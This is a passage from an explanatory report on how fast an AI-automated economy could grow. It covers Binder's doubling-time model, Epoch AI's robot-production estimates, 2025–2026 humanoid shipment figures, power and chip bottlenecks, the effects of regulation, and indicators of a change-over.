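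Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy now makes little of them relative to what fast growth needs. Construction takes longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy's size because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years after full automation utilities would reach each level.

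| Output of utilities | Free labour, present hours | Robots and computers, present hours | Robots and computers, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the last column, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the steady doubling time of about one year for this version of the model. By then the economy has roughly the right mix of industries. Tearing down shops and offices to reuse their materials would bring the first doubling forward by a few months at most, because people still use most of what exists and houses contain little that would be useful in a factory.

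These figures assume that new plants work as soon as someone pays for them and that the planner can invest any share of output. The next table relaxes both assumptions for an economy that runs day and night.

| | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling, investing up to 50% of GDP | 2.6 years | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| First doubling, investing up to 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
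| Second doubling complete, investing up to 50% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Second doubling complete, investing up to 30% | 6.6 | 8.5 | More than 10 |

A one-year delay puts off the first doubling by about three years, while cutting investment from 50% to 30% of GDP puts it off by about one year. Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling.

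In the model, the planner makes no mistakes and automated production works well from the first day, so the change-over would probably take real investors longer. On the other hand, the model leaves out the period when people still do part of the work, and industry may already have shifted towards machinery and automation by the end of it.

### How fast people could build robots

Denain and Rivière (2026) study that earlier period in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so demand for them is almost unlimited, but human engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They deliberately leave out robots that help build robots.

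They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend much, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Production of robot arms, a mature business, was about 570,000 a year and doubled only every eight years.

A comparison of yearly growth before and after past shocks indicates how far sudden demand can speed up production. A growth figure of 2 means output doubled each year.

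| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold |

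In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. A similar rise would let makers of robot arms, drones and other established robots double their output every 10 to 16 months. If the shock came at the end of 2027, this method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. War is an imperfect guide because governments could order car factories to make tanks, a power robot companies lack, but robots that replace workers might attract far more money than any of these products did.

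The time needed to build new factories would slow the change-over for the first year or so. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West. They estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars, while Binder puts it at 168 days. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

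Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate, by comparison with battery and car plants, that these factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. If each person worked 1,800 hours a year, that would be only 7 to 22 hours of work per robot, which looks low for a machine with so many joints and cables. Agility, an American robot maker, plans 500 staff for a factory of 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio the 20 plants would need almost 800,000 people. A large industrial country could probably still find that many, so robot output could grow several hundredfold before a shortage of assembly workers became the main limit, as long as suppliers could keep up.

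Makers of precision gearboxes are the suppliers most likely to fall behind. Motors spin fast but with little force, and a gearbox trades speed for force at each main joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 gearboxes. A typical one needs six of the planetary type, which is used in joints such as thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. Roller screws, force sensors and position sensors would become scarce at a little over a million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are nowhere near a limit.

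Gearbox makers can expand, since the work needs no clean rooms and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would lower that number because they need many motorised joints, about 50 per hand in Tesla's current design. Considering both factories and parts, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

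Binder cites Epoch AI's range of 5 to 15 million to support his model, but that range covers only gearboxes. His model has more than 20 million robots at work in the United States about four years after full automation. If world output reached 7.5 million robots a year after three years and then doubled again, companies would have built about 17 million by the end of the fourth year. His model therefore has slightly more robots in one country than Denain and Rivière's middle estimate allows for the whole world. Robots that helped build gearbox factories could close the gap, but people would have to build the first few million robots with little help from other robots.

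### Actual shipments of humanoids

Sales of humanoid robots have grown quickly from almost nothing. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for that year, while the research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026), counted a little over 13,000. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ more.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
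|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 |

The IDC figure comes from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and the others come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The counts probably differ partly because the research firms define "humanoid" differently. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in that half-year, of which only 921 were full-size, and Counterpoint's figure for UBTECH is about a thousand. Including the small ones would raise Counterpoint's total by about two-thirds.

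At least another 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, bringing Counterpoint's count for the year to over 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Shipments could fall by a quarter in the last three months and still reach Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 for 2026. At that level, output would have doubled about every seven months since 2025, slightly slower than Epoch AI's earlier trend.

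Few of these robots produce anything. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 60% went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. About 4,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses in six months, or one for every 70 robot arms made in that time. Most of the increase in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops.

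Industry forecasters expect the pace to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which means doubling about every 14 months from 50,000 in 2026. The 2030 figure is about as many as today's gearbox industry could supply, and about a third of the lowest output that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a surge in demand. That surge depends on robots becoming useful enough to do paid work.

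### Queues for power and chips

The construction of AI data centres is already a test of how fast industry can expand when money is plentiful. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2025 figure equals about 6% of all American investment that year, although the firms spent some of it abroad.

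Suppliers of power equipment have not kept up. GE Vernova, an American maker of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Running nonstop, those turbines would generate about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use that much electricity in 2030, about twice what they use now, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency also says that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support.

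If the agency is right, data centres will need four or five years to double their electricity use, even with some of the world's richest companies paying. In Binder's model, the output of all American utilities doubles in about the same time. That would be a far larger job, and today's experience suggests it would be hard to finish on schedule without a great many robots already at work.

Binder argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* that long waits for turbines and transformers come from order backlogs, since each machine takes much less time to build. If a manufacturer delivers 23 gigawatts a year, for example, a backlog of 116 gigawatts means a five-year wait even if each turbine takes only a year to make. Doubling the number of turbine factories would halve the wait. This is a good reason to ignore backlogs when calculating steady growth, but they matter during the change-over,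 before the extra factories exist. Manufacturers may also hesitate to build those factories, since a turbine factory loses money if the boom ends before it opens.

Chips could also hold back the change-over, because the extra chip factories Binder counts on for steady growth don't exist yet either. A commenter on *AI industrial takeoff part 1* thought slow growth in chip production was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial expansion, though many people seem to expect it to be the bottleneck. How serious the shortage would be depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder prices a server that can do the mental work of 130 people at $425,000. At that price, the roughly $760 billion of spending forecast for 2026 would buy enough servers to replace some 230 million people. If each worker took 100 times as much computing, it would replace only 2.3 million, and chips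 would probably limit growth for years.

### Would slow adoption and regulation only delay growth?

Companies often take decades to adopt a new machine, and governments may restrict robots, but Binder argues that neither would change much in the long run. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human thinking will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years of slow adoption would matter little by comparison. Using an AI that can already do the job would also be more like hiring a skilled worker than learning to use a new technology, and people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

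The model of a few automated factories supports this view, because existing firms don't have to change. If most owners refused to automate but a few investors put 0.1% of American output, or about $30 billion a year, into new factories, those factories could outgrow everyone else within about 12 years. The five technology firms already spend more than ten times that amount.

Mining is a less encouraging precedent. Driverless trucks save nearly all the drivers' time, yet over 95% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders still needed an operator on board in late 2025. The number of driverless trucks grew by 84% in the year to July 2025 and by 48% in the following year. But mines run their trucks for many years before replacing them, and each mine has to redesign its roads and routines to use driverless ones. Slow adoption like this would have more effect in the early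 years, when most capital is old, than after the capital stock has doubled several times.

The effect of rules and permits depends on whether they cause a single delay or delay every new plant. If a country bans robots for five years and then allows them without limits, growth starts five years late but is then as fast as it would have been without the ban. If every finished factory stands idle for a year until the grid can connect it, growth falls from 0.79 a year to 0.49, according to the earlier formula for delays. With a five-year wait, growth falls to 0.24 a year, and the economy takes almost three years to double.

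A wait before construction need not slow growth, because it doesn't tie up any equipment and companies can apply early. However, a company that doubles in size every year and has to apply five years ahead must ask permission for 32 times as many factories as it has now, which few officials would approve. If a grid operator can connect only 50 gigawatts of new power plants a year, a 1,000-gigawatt system takes 20 years to double, however many robots are ready to build. A production chain could avoid this limit by generating its own power beside its factories, provided it could get the land and the permits.

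Binder expects regulation to slow robots but doubts it could stop them, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even an agreement between the United States and China would fail unless they could stop every other country too.

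This argument is persuasive for ordinary factories. It is weaker for advanced chips, which few companies can make, so a handful of governments could hold back automation elsewhere by restricting chip sales. Rivalry also works slowly, because a government might keep strict rules for a decade before the disadvantage became obvious. Its voters may also care more about jobs, noise and farmland than about industrial output. Slow adoption by existing firms would therefore probably only delay fast growth, while permits and grid connections could limit its pace for as long as every new plant had to wait for them.

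### Signs that growth is speeding up

The first signs could look like an ordinary boom. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Idle factories would start up again and might employ more people, so rising factory employment would not show that automation had stalled. Rising pay could mean either that people had become the limit on growth or that investors were competing to build.

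Heavy spending by itself shows only what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter point out that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. A better sign would be that more investment adds to the stock of machines instead of replacing old ones. If the stock grows at rate g and wears out at rate δ, the share of investment that adds to it is

g/(g + δ)

In the United States, 13.6% of equipment investment in 2024 added to the stock, and the rest replaced worn-out equipment. If equipment wears out by 13% a year, the stock was growing by about 2% a year. At that rate of wear, growth of 20% a year would raise the share to 61%. General inflation would not raise this share, because it increases the prices of additional and replacement machines alike.

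Comparing output with hours of work, including hours at suppliers, would distinguish automation from an ordinary boom. In an ordinary boom, twice as many machines take nearly twice as many hours. If a country doubled its output of machinery in three years while the hours behind it stayed the same, the human share would have halved, which is fast enough to keep up with growth. Statistics agencies already collect most of the data, but they publish input-output tables years late. Companies could report hours per robot or per tonne of ore much sooner.

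For robots, the number working in production is a more useful measure than total shipments. Humanoid shipments could double again in 2027 with most of the robots still used for entertainment or serving drinks. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, and annual growth of 50% or more would be a much stronger sign of a change-over, especially if gearbox makers were expanding at a similar pace and buyers ordered more robots after a year of use. It would also help to know how many hours the robots run and how often people have to step in, but few makers publish these figures.

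Faster growth in electricity generation would probably be a late sign of the change. Generation has to grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, but in Binder's model the output of machinery and metals accelerates sharply well before power does. A country's machine-tool output could therefore double every year while its power supply still grew slowly. Turbine makers would have to deliver more each year, and the wait for a new turbine would have to shrink, before generation rose much.
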